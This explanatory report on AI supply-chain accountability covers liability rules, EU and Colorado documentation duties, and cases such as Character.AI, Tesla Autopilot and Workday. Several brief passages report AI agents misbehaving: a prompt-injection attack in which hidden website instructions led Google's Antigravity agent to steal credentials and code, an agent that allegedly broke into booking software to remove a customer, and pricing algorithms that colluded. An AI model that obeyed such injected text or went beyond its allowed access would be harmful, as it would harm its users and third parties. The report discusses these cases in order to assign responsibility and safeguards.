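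One theory of liability was that Google might be a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The US District Court held that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a firm had designed car seats with a carmaker, and the court had not considered that substantial participation in building the car.

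The other main ground was aiding and abetting, which requires that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. Carelessly failing to know is not enough. Garcia pointed to warnings by Google employees that people might read too much into what such models wrote. The US District Court thought these warnings could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

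On assistance, the judge distinguished Google's services from routine ones. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid terrorists merely by letting them use a platform that was open to everyone. Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly fitted them to Character Technologies' needs. The court also allowed a claim that Google had unfairly benefited from Setzer's data, but only if Google had received the data directly, not merely gained access to a model that Character Technologies had trained on users' data.

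Google has a reasonable answer to at least part of this. Its spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created any component of the app. Concerns about an older model are also weak evidence that Google knew another company's product was defective two years later. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to fix the problem.

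No court will test those points in this case if the settlement holds. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar lawsuits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Calvert (2026) points out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that settlements leave open whether a chatbot is a product, how to prove that one caused a suicide, and whether the US Constitution protects its output as speech.

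### Paying for work and taking part in it

The ruling does not support holding an investor liable simply for providing money. The US District Court based its reasoning about Google on the technology and the tailored services, and the $2.7 billion licence came after Setzer's death. When the court discussed the founders, it also repeated the ordinary rule that owning a company's shares does not make someone liable for its debts. To hold an owner liable, a plaintiff has to show that the owner dominated the company and used it for an improper purpose.

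When dividing up duties, it helps to ask what an investor does besides supplying money. The table applies the court's reasoning and the wider idea of control. The law remains unsettled, so the table is only a guide to assigning duties.

| What the investor does | Paying or taking part? | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares and votes | Paying | Ask about the main risks and vote accordingly |
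| Makes its money conditional on a testing plan | Paying, with more influence | Read the results and act on them |
| Rents out computing on the same terms as for everyone | Supplying a routine service | Enforce its own terms of use |
| Adapts computing or software to the developer's product | Probably taking part | Assess the risks of that product |
| Supplies a model, code or engineers | Taking part | Test what it supplies and pass on known faults |
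| Sets the launch date or overrules a safety decision | Taking part | Answer for that decision as the developer would |

An investor can be in several rows at once and can move between them without a new contract. If the venture fund sends an engineer to help the software firm finish the diabetes tool, the fund is now taking part in development, and somebody should update its entry in the list of actors that week.

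The requirement of actual knowledge could tempt a fund to avoid seeing test reports so that it cannot know about a defect. But the US District Court's test also requires substantial assistance, so a fund that only holds shares risks less by reading a report than a supplier of custom technology does. It is less clear whether new investment could count as substantial assistance, so a fund that has seen bad results should take legal advice before it invests again. If the report shows that the tool misses kidney disease in older patients, the fund can write to the board, ask for a date by which the firm will fix the fault or stop selling the tool for those patients, and hold back its next payment until then.

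## Passing information and obligations from one actor to the next

Even if every organisation behind a system carries out its own duties, patients can end up less well protected when nobody passes on what has changed. Suppose a hospital sets the diabetes tool to raise an alert for any patient with a risk score above 60, having found in tests that this cut-off catches 80% of the patients who go on to develop kidney disease. The company that trained the underlying model then tests and releases a new version, and the software firm installs it after checking that the tool's overall accuracy has improved. But the new scores run slightly lower, so the same cut-off now catches only 60%. If the tool scores 50 patients each quarter who go on to develop the disease, it will miss 20 of them instead of 10 every quarter until the hospital compares the scores with diagnoses. A message before the update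 would have given the hospital a reason to retest and lower its cut-off.

### What has to move, and by when

The law sets few of the deadlines below, and the rest are suggestions for a system that could injure somebody. Drift means a gradual change in how well a system performs, for example because the hospital's patients have changed.

| Information | Who sends it | Who needs it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
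| Intended and excluded uses | Developer | Deployers and firms that build on the model | Before they sign |
| Test results, with the version and the kinds of patient tested | Developer | Deployers, and funders whose payments depend on the results | Before purchase or payment |
| Known limits and failures | Developer | The deployer's supervisors as well as its purchasing office | Before first use, and immediately if a new one could hurt somebody |
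| Changes of version | Model developer, then system developer | Everyone who tested the old version | Early enough to retest |
| Serious incidents | Deployer | System developer, then model developer | Within 24 hours |
| Drift in performance | Deployer | System developer | Every quarter, or immediately if errors pass an agreed limit |
| Unexpected uses | Deployer, or whoever hosts the model | Developer | As soon as somebody notices |

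The software firm has the hardest job because it has to translate between the model's developer and the hospital. A developer's note that a model has become less reliable on long documents means little to a clinician, so the firm has to work out that patients with long medical histories may now get worse predictions. Likewise, a hospital's complaint about "odd scores on Ward 6" is no use to the developer until the firm finds out which inputs produced the scores.

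Deployers may also have a reason not to look for problems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that an organisation that monitors carefully produces evidence that a regulator can use against it, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A contract can weaken this incentive a little, for instance by barring the supplier from ending the service because a customer reported a fault, but it cannot stop a regulator from using the report.

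### What EU law requires suppliers to pass on

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and how people should supervise it.

The provider of a general-purpose model must already give firms that build on it a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this requirement too vague. A provider could arguably comply by reporting strong results across many tasks and adding a few general warnings, and the Act offers few procedures for demanding more detail. The information is also generic by design. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of a developer that documents known bias in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between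 a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The bank, or the firm that sells to it, has to run its own tests to find out.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the written agreement between a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to cover technical access as well as documents. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but those that publish general-purpose models are not. A software firm that cleans patient records with a free library therefore has no right to an agreement with the volunteers who maintain it. The firm should freeze the version it has tested and check each update itself.

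### How incident deadlines add up

Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The general limit is 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Limits range from two to 15 days depending on severity and type, according to Jones Walker (2025), a law firm.

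The provider's reporting deadline may run from when the deployer learns of an incident, so slow handovers can use up the provider's time. Suppose a report has to pass from a hospital to a reseller, then to the software firm, and finally to the model's developer. If each contract allows five days to pass it on, the software firm hears on day 10 and the developer on day 15, which may be the day the official report is due. With a 24-hour limit at each handover, the developer hears on day 3.

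The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the draft gives a deployer 24 hours to inform the provider. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, or the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer. A hospital could then have to investigate software it has no means of examining. It can reduce this risk by insisting that the provider have a contact on duty at weekends. The Commission wrote the draft before the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so the final wording may differ.

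Developers of the most capable models also depend on these reports. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, including the dates and the resulting harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that they provide these details to the best of their knowledge. They may know very little if their customers tell them nothing.

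### Colorado's documentation rules

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it ever took effect. The new one, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and education. It largely exempts hospitals and medical devices under federal oversight, so the diabetes tool would probably fall outside it. A tool that ranks job applicants would be covered, even at a hospital. A developer must give each deployer:

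- the tool's intended uses, and any uses it knows to be harmful or inappropriate
- the categories of data used in training, as far as it knows them
- known limitations, including when not to use the tool
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- what the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers

A particularly useful provision of the law requires a developer to say so if it withholds information that the deployer needs for those notices, so the deployer at least knows that something is missing. But the list does not include test results, and developers need only announce material updates "within a reasonable time", which does not clearly mean before the update.

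Information that a developer doesn't supply may never reach the person affected. After rejecting an applicant, an employer has 30 days to explain what role an AI tool played and how to ask for details such as the tool's name, version and developer. The employer has to provide those details only to the extent that the developer supplied them.

The law does not require a deployer to report problems to the developer. It also drops the 2024 law's requirement to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out. If an employer notices that its hiring tool rejects older applicants unusually often, only a contract would require it to tell the developer, which could fix the tool for everyone.

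The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of an extra employee in the first year. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding and gives businesses little to plan around. Deployers likewise cannot count on the state to obtain a missing document for them.

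### Contract terms that carry duties

Contracts can supply most of what these laws leave out, but small differences in wording matter a great deal.

| Term | Wording that achieves little | Wording that carries a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use | The customer must not use the system for "high-risk" purposes | A list of forbidden uses that matches the sales materials, and a duty to report uses outside it |
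| Audit and testing | The customer may see a certificate | The customer or its evaluator may test each version on its own cases and read outside test reports |
| Notice of changes | The supplier may update the system at any time | 30 days' notice, a description of the change, and access to the old version for another 60 days |
| Incident deadlines | The customer reports problems "promptly" | Each side tells the other within 24 hours, and the supplier warns its other customers |
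| Right to suspend | The supplier may suspend the service at its discretion | Either side may stop immediately if somebody could get hurt, and the customer pays nothing during the suspension |

Incident clauses often require reporting in only one direction. If the diabetes tool fails at one hospital, the others need to know before it fails there too, and only the supplier has the full list of customers. A supplier that suspends a tool without warning may also leave a ward without a check that its staff rely on, so the hospital should keep a written procedure for working without the tool.

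A firm's promises to its customers depend on what its suppliers have promised it. The software firm cannot safely offer hospitals 30 days' notice of changes if its model supplier gives it only seven. It can negotiate a longer period, pay for continued access to a fixed version, or offer the hospitals seven days and explain why. It should compare the two contracts before signing either. An investor could ask to see that comparison before investing, and a research funder could ask a consortium for one before signing the grant agreement.

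### When the supplier writes the terms

A small customer of a large AI company usually gets standard terms that it can only accept or decline. Suppose a rural hospital accepts terms that require it to verify every output, forbid "unsafe" uses without defining them, and let the supplier change the model without notice. These terms cover nearly the same subjects as the table above, but they assign the work to the hospital while the supplier keeps control, so the hospital must check a model that may change at any time.

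Gardhouse and colleagues cite the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy as evidence that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users in this way. They warn that this shift can undermine risk management when users lack practical control. But giving customers duties can be reasonable. For example, a supplier can fairly ban customers from using its chatbot to rank job applicants if it has not tested the chatbot for that purpose and does not advertise it for hiring.

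Colorado's law gives suppliers a strong reason to ban the use of their chatbots for consequential decisions. It exempts tools that converse in ordinary language if an acceptable-use policy prohibits that use and nobody markets, configures or intends the tools for it. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects this exemption to cover most general-purpose chatbots. An employer that ignores the policy and configures a chatbot to rank applicants would probably still have to give them notices, because the exemption applies only if nobody configures the tool for such decisions. However, the supplier may not have to give the employer any documentation.

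The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are stricter with suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not help the provider of a general-purpose system if its materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This approach is better because a supplier should not be able to advertise a use on its website while prohibiting it in its terms.

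A customer that cannot change the contract terms can still work out what it would need to carry out each duty they assign to it. If it has to verify outputs, for example, it needs a list of the system's known failures and a stable version to test. It may get these by buying through a regional network or a software firm with more bargaining power. If it cannot get them, it should restrict the system to uses it can check alone, or choose another supplier. Colorado law also voids some clauses that make one party cover the other's liability for discrimination.

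Regulators can help where bargaining fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* predicted that Britain would designate major AI providers as critical third parties to the financial system by the end of 2026. Designation would place some governance duties directly on the providers, so a small bank would not have to negotiate for them.

### Evidence that information gets lost

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 practitioners for their 2023 paper, and many took responsibility only for their own components. Normal software practice helps to explain why. Engineers build software from separate modules, and others can use a good module without knowing how it works inside. This saves a lot of effort, but it also encourages engineers to regard the final use as someone else's concern. The interviews predate the wide use of AI agents.

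In the same year, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh published *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* relies on for its account of how AI supply chains divide accountability. They describe organisations linked by flows of data, each with a limited view of the others, and call this limit the "accountability horizon". Even a conscientious engineer may not know who uses the product two contracts away. A clause requiring each customer to pass on safety notices would help with this, while training engineers in ethics would do little.

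In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although deployers most need the last two. Many of these models are small projects that no hospital would consider using, so the study is weaker evidence about commercial suppliers.

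The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, covers the large companies. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. How people used the models after release, and with what effects, were among the topics the companies disclosed least about, which suggests that information coming back from deployers rarely reaches anyone else. Zhu similarly found that when companies revised their safety frameworks, they left 30% of material changes out of their own accounts.

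### Tracing a fault through an agent

An agent makes all of this harder because one task can pass through several firms' products in seconds. Suppose a hospital's agent books follow-up appointments using one company's model, a second company's calendar and a third company's search tool, and a fourth company has assembled them. A typical booking takes 30 steps, and each step works 99% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the booking:

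Share of bookings that succeed = 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

About one booking in four fails, even though every supplier can truthfully report that its component is 99% reliable. Someone has to test the whole agent, and the company that assembled it is the obvious choice.

Finding the cause of a particular failure is harder still. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an attack in which instructions hidden in a website led Antigravity, a Google AI agent, to steal a user's credentials and code. The attackers were plainly to blame, but several safeguards could have stopped them. The model could have ignored the instructions, the browsing tool could have filtered them out, or the agent's settings could have blocked access to the credentials. If a different firm had supplied each part, each firm could have blamed the other two.

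Sometimes a problem arises even though no component is faulty. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which, research found, colluded to raise margins. Such a problem may not show up in one company's logs, because it arises from how several systems respond to one another. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body should pool the information needed to detect such patterns.

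The law covers some suppliers poorly. Firms that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, so their duties depend mainly on contracts. The AI Office may write voluntary model terms, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these will be enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that an agent may also bring in another AI system partway through a task. In that case, nobody can have signed an agreement with the supplier beforehand. The simplest solution is to let the agent use only tools on an approved list, and to add a tool only after its supplier has accepted the incident and logging terms.

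Investigators often cannot find the fault by running the task again, because the model may respond differently the second time. They need a record from the first run. The company that assembled the agent should give each task a number that every supplier stores with its own logs, and record the following for each step:

- the component and its version
- what went in and what came out
- the permission the agent used
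- the person who approved the step, if anyone did

All the suppliers should keep these logs for the same period. The AI Act's minimum for deployers is six months, which is too short if a missed appointment delays a diagnosis by a year. The logs will contain patient data, so the contracts must also specify who may read them and when to delete them.

A quick repair can destroy evidence. Under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation into an incident. Freshfields reports that the draft guidance lists modifying log files as an example of such an alteration. The hospital can switch the agent off immediately, but the suppliers should save a copy of the versions and settings in use before they fix anything. The company that assembled the agent can test these arrangements before launch by planting a harmless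 fault in one component and timing how long the suppliers take to find it.

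## Dividing the cost when harm occurs

The duties that organisations agree among themselves do not always determine who is liable for harm. A contract may make the hospital responsible for monitoring the diabetes tool, but an injured patient never signed it and can still sue the software firm. The outcome depends mainly on what the patient has to prove and how the defendants divide the compensation.

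### What the victim has to prove

Under negligence, a defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The patient would have to show, for example, that a reasonable firm would have tested the tool on older people. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting. Product liability is often a milder form of strict liability, in which the victim must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless.

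Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which the choice between strict liability and negligence would matter. A user told his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. If the developer were strictly liable, that customer would only have to show that the agent did it and what the loss was. Under negligence, the customer would also have to show what the developer or the user should have done differently.

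Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Negligence is harder to prove than strict liability, particularly while nobody has settled what reasonable testing of an AI system involves. But a court could sometimes infer fault without examining the software. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

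### How the prospect of paying affects care

Suppose a new version of the diabetes tool has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and the software firm alone would be to blame. A $150,000 test would cut that chance to 1%. The table shows the firm's expected costs if it can pay any damages in full and a court would regard the test as reasonable care.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
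| Expected harm to patients | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's expected cost under negligence | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Firm's expected cost under strict liability | $500,000 | $250,000 |

The firm runs the test under either rule. The patients bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm under negligence, and the firm bears it under strict liability.

That difference can decide whether the firm launches the tool. If the firm expects to earn $200,000 before these costs, it gains $50,000 under negligence and loses $50,000 under strict liability. Staying off the market is the right result if the firm's earnings reflect the tool's whole value. But if patients also get benefits worth more than $50,000 that the firm cannot charge for, strict liability deprives them of a useful product. Much of the dispute over AI liability is about how often this would happen.

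Liability also affects a company's directors. Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate governance, argues in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that successful lawsuits over AI can be red flags that require directors to pay closer attention. On this view, a hospital board that learns of a judgment over another hospital's AI tool would have a stronger duty to ask about the tools its own hospital uses.

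### Sharing a $10 million bill

Usually several organisations have contributed to the harm. Under comparative fault, the court gives each party a percentage of the blame. The victim may get a percentage too, so a patient who ignored two letters about a blood test might lose a tenth of the award.

Suppose a court awards $10 million to patients whose kidney disease the tool missed, and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital that deployed the tool and 10% to an investor. The investor is partly at fault because it overruled the developer's decision to delay the launch. Like Google in the Character.AI case, it faces a claim for taking part, whereas an investor that had only supplied money would probably owe nothing. The developer is a start-up with $1 million left.

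Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patients cannot recover the other $5 million that the developer owes. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable to the patients for the whole amount, so the hospital and the investor have to cover the shortfall.

| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
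| Developer | 60% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hospital | 30% | $3 million | $6.75 million |
| Investor | 10% | $1 million | $2.25 million |
| Patients receive | | $5 million | $10 million |

The last column assumes that the hospital and the investor divide the shortfall three to one, in line with their fault. The patients could instead collect everything from the hospital and leave it to pursue the others. If the hospital recovered only $1 million from each of them, it would pay $8 million although it was 30% at fault.

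Joint and several liability seems the better rule for physical injury. The hospital and the investor chose to deal with the start-up and could have looked at its finances, which the patients could not. But the rule can be very harsh on a wealthy defendant with 1% of the fault. Texas limits it to defendants with more than 50% of the fault. In this example, only the start-up would meet that threshold, so the patients would again receive $5 million.

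### Start-ups that cannot pay

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes also has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which has a 5% chance of causing $10 million in harm, has only $1 million to lose. Its expected cost without the test is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. With the test, which costs $150,000 and lowers the chance of harm to 1%, its expected cost is $160,000. Even under strict liability, the firm does better by skipping the test, although the test would reduce the expected harm to patients by $400,000.

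Compulsory insurance could deal with both problems, as it does for drivers in many countries. If the start-up in the $10 million case had carried $5 million of cover, it could have paid its full $6 million, and the patients would have received everything under either rule. Insurance can also restore the firm's incentive to test. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover for the new version would cost about $500,000 without the test and $100,000 with it. Including the price of the test, the firm would spend $250,000 if it tested and $500,000 if it didn't.

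This works only if the insurer can tell a good test from a bad one and sets its price accordingly. Insurers have little history of AI claims, and some would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A legal duty to insure could keep small firms out of the market if nobody will sell them a policy or they can't afford one.

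Actors can require insurance without waiting for a law. The hospital can ask for proof of cover before it signs, and the investor can make cover a condition of its next payment. Both should read the exclusions, because a general business policy may not cover harm from a wrong prediction. Joint and several liability gives them a good reason to require cover, since they would otherwise have to pay the start-up's share.

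### Colorado's rules on fault

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. SB 26-189, which replaced it, drops that duty and contains more detail on how to divide the cost of discrimination. The 2024 act gave individuals no right to sue under it and had no general rule for dividing damages, so Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* oversimplifies when it describes the change as a move from joint and several liability to comparative fault.

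The new rules apply when someone sues under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws over a decision that an automated tool materially influenced. The court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The rules do not create joint and several liability, but they leave it in place where existing law allows it.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose a developer sells a tool for ranking job applicants, and the tool marks down older people. The developer can be liable for its part if an employer uses the tool for hiring, but not, under these rules, if the employer uses it to choose whom to lay off, which the developer never intended or offered. Because marketing counts, a developer can be liable for uses that its sales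 staff promised, even if its user manual describes narrower ones.

The law also restricts indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability. If the hiring tool's standard contract makes the employer pay for discrimination that results from the developer's own acts, that clause is void. It can stand, however, if the employer used the tool for an unintended purpose and the developer had met its documentation duties. A clause that makes the developer pay for discrimination that results from the employer's own acts is also void. Both parties may still buy insurance, so a small employer can protect itself from a large claim.

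The consumer group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), objects that the state removed the duty of care and that individuals cannot sue companies for violating the act. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under older law, but that claim may be harder to prove without the impact assessments that the 2024 act required.

### What the EU kept and what it withdrew

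EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, and older ones remain under the 1985 directive. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless conduct, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

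| | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim shows | A defective product caused the harm | Somebody was at fault |
| Who may have to pay | Manufacturers, makers of defective components, importers and some other sellers | Anyone at fault, including deployers |
| Harm covered | Death, injury including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data | Whatever national fault law covers, which could include discrimination |
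| Help with proof | Courts can order disclosure, and presume a defect or its causal role in difficult cases | Courts could have ordered disclosure for high-risk systems and presumed a causal link in some cases |

A patient injured by a new version of the diabetes tool could sue the software firm. If a defect in the underlying model caused the injury, the patient could also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. The software firm can then try to recover money from the developer, unless the developer is a small or very small company and the firm has agreed to waive that right.

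The directive does not normally apply to the hospital, because using a product does not make it the manufacturer. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool can become one. Otherwise, a patient suing the hospital has to rely on national negligence law, which differs between the 27 countries. Giving a grant or buying shares does not make a funder a manufacturer either. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for any defects the software introduces.

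The withdrawal therefore matters most for claims against deployers and for harm other than injury or damage. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased tool cannot claim for the discrimination under the Product Liability Directive.

### Tesla's share of a fatal crash

The best-known US verdict concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

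In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury put the rest of the fault on McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. It valued the harm at about $129 million:

Tesla's share of the compensation = 33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Punitive damages = $200 million

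Total ≈ $243 million

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's 67% share. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, made up more than four-fifths of the total, so they mattered far more in this case than the division of fault.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla's supporters reply that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its time. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause other crashes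 if the car reacted to a false threat.

That last objection is reasonable when applied to braking, but weaker when applied to a limit on where Autopilot works. Tesla could not stop McGee from dropping his phone, but it could foresee that some drivers would stop watching the road, and it controlled where they could use Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

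The Chamber's co-signers include a trade association whose members hold nearly 63% of the US property and casualty insurance market. Insurers pay many liability claims, so they have a direct interest in smaller verdicts. They would also have to sell any compulsory AI cover.

### When a vendor acts for an employer

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

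US employment law applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024, a federal court in California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the plaintiff, Mobley, argue that it was the employers' agent. He had alleged that employers delegated to Workday's software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The court contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by the employer's own rules. In May 2025, the court allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminated.

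If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable under federal law even though the employer makes the final hiring decision. The employer would remain liable too. One vendor's tool may screen applicants for thousands of employers, so a single fault could produce a much larger claim against the vendor than against any of its customers. Vendors can reduce this risk by testing for bias before release, and employers should ask to see the results.

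### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it includes civil penalties for violations and leaves states free to adopt stronger rules. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they may deter a developer without compensating anyone.

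The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That could cover an agent that hacks a stranger's website while doing something else for its user. How the cost is divided would then depend heavily on whether the developer could recover part of it from a deployer that had given the agent too much access.

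A general statement that developers are liable leaves such questions open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a different plan for this. The paper supports liability for severe harms as a backstop to other obligations, but notes that the plan states it as a single principle, which someone still has to turn into a workable standard.

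Other proposals go in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private individuals sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead shield developers from some liability if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). This second approach could expose deployers to more lawsuits, because victims who cannot sue the developer have more reason to sue a deployer such as a hospital.

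### The dispute over strict liability for developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, wants strict liability for the worst harms. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. All covered developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified copies.

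The institute's main argument is that victims cannot prove a developer was careless when the records of its design and training choices are inside the company. It also argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. The bill would exempt deployers, although they could still face ordinary negligence claims. It would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

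The venture capital firm a16z takes nearly the opposite position in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt an AI system to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. The guide also recommends that each defendant pay only its own share, and that lawmakers consider caps on damages and a time limit on claims after a product's release. The firm accepts that liability should generally fall on the cheapest cost avoider, but argues that developers held responsible for every misuse would make their products much less useful, and that only large companies could afford the lawsuits.

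a16z is open about having an interest. It says that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it needs a market that the public trusts. That is a real reason to want some liability, but the firm also invests in AI start-ups, which are generally worth more when they expect to pay less in damages. In the $10 million example, several liability would save the investor $1.25 million and the hospital $3.75 million, and save the insolvent start-up nothing. It would help a start-up that had some money and a small share of the fault. A damages cap of $4 million would leave the patients $6 million short even if every defendant could pay.

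The presumption that users are liable makes sense when somebody deliberately uses a general chatbot to commit fraud. It does not fit the diabetes tool, where a clinician can follow the instructions and still get a wrong prediction. It would also leave the victims of a catastrophe largely uncompensated, since a person who used a model to build a weapon could not pay for the damage.

Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies and stands to earn fees from these cases, told Axios that existing consumer and product law can handle many of them. Petrin also thinks existing law mostly adapts, and prefers targeted reforms and higher standards of care for companies over strict liability. Politicians have been cautious about liability too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that after California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that included liability for developers, three prominent state bills left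 it out and concentrated on transparency.

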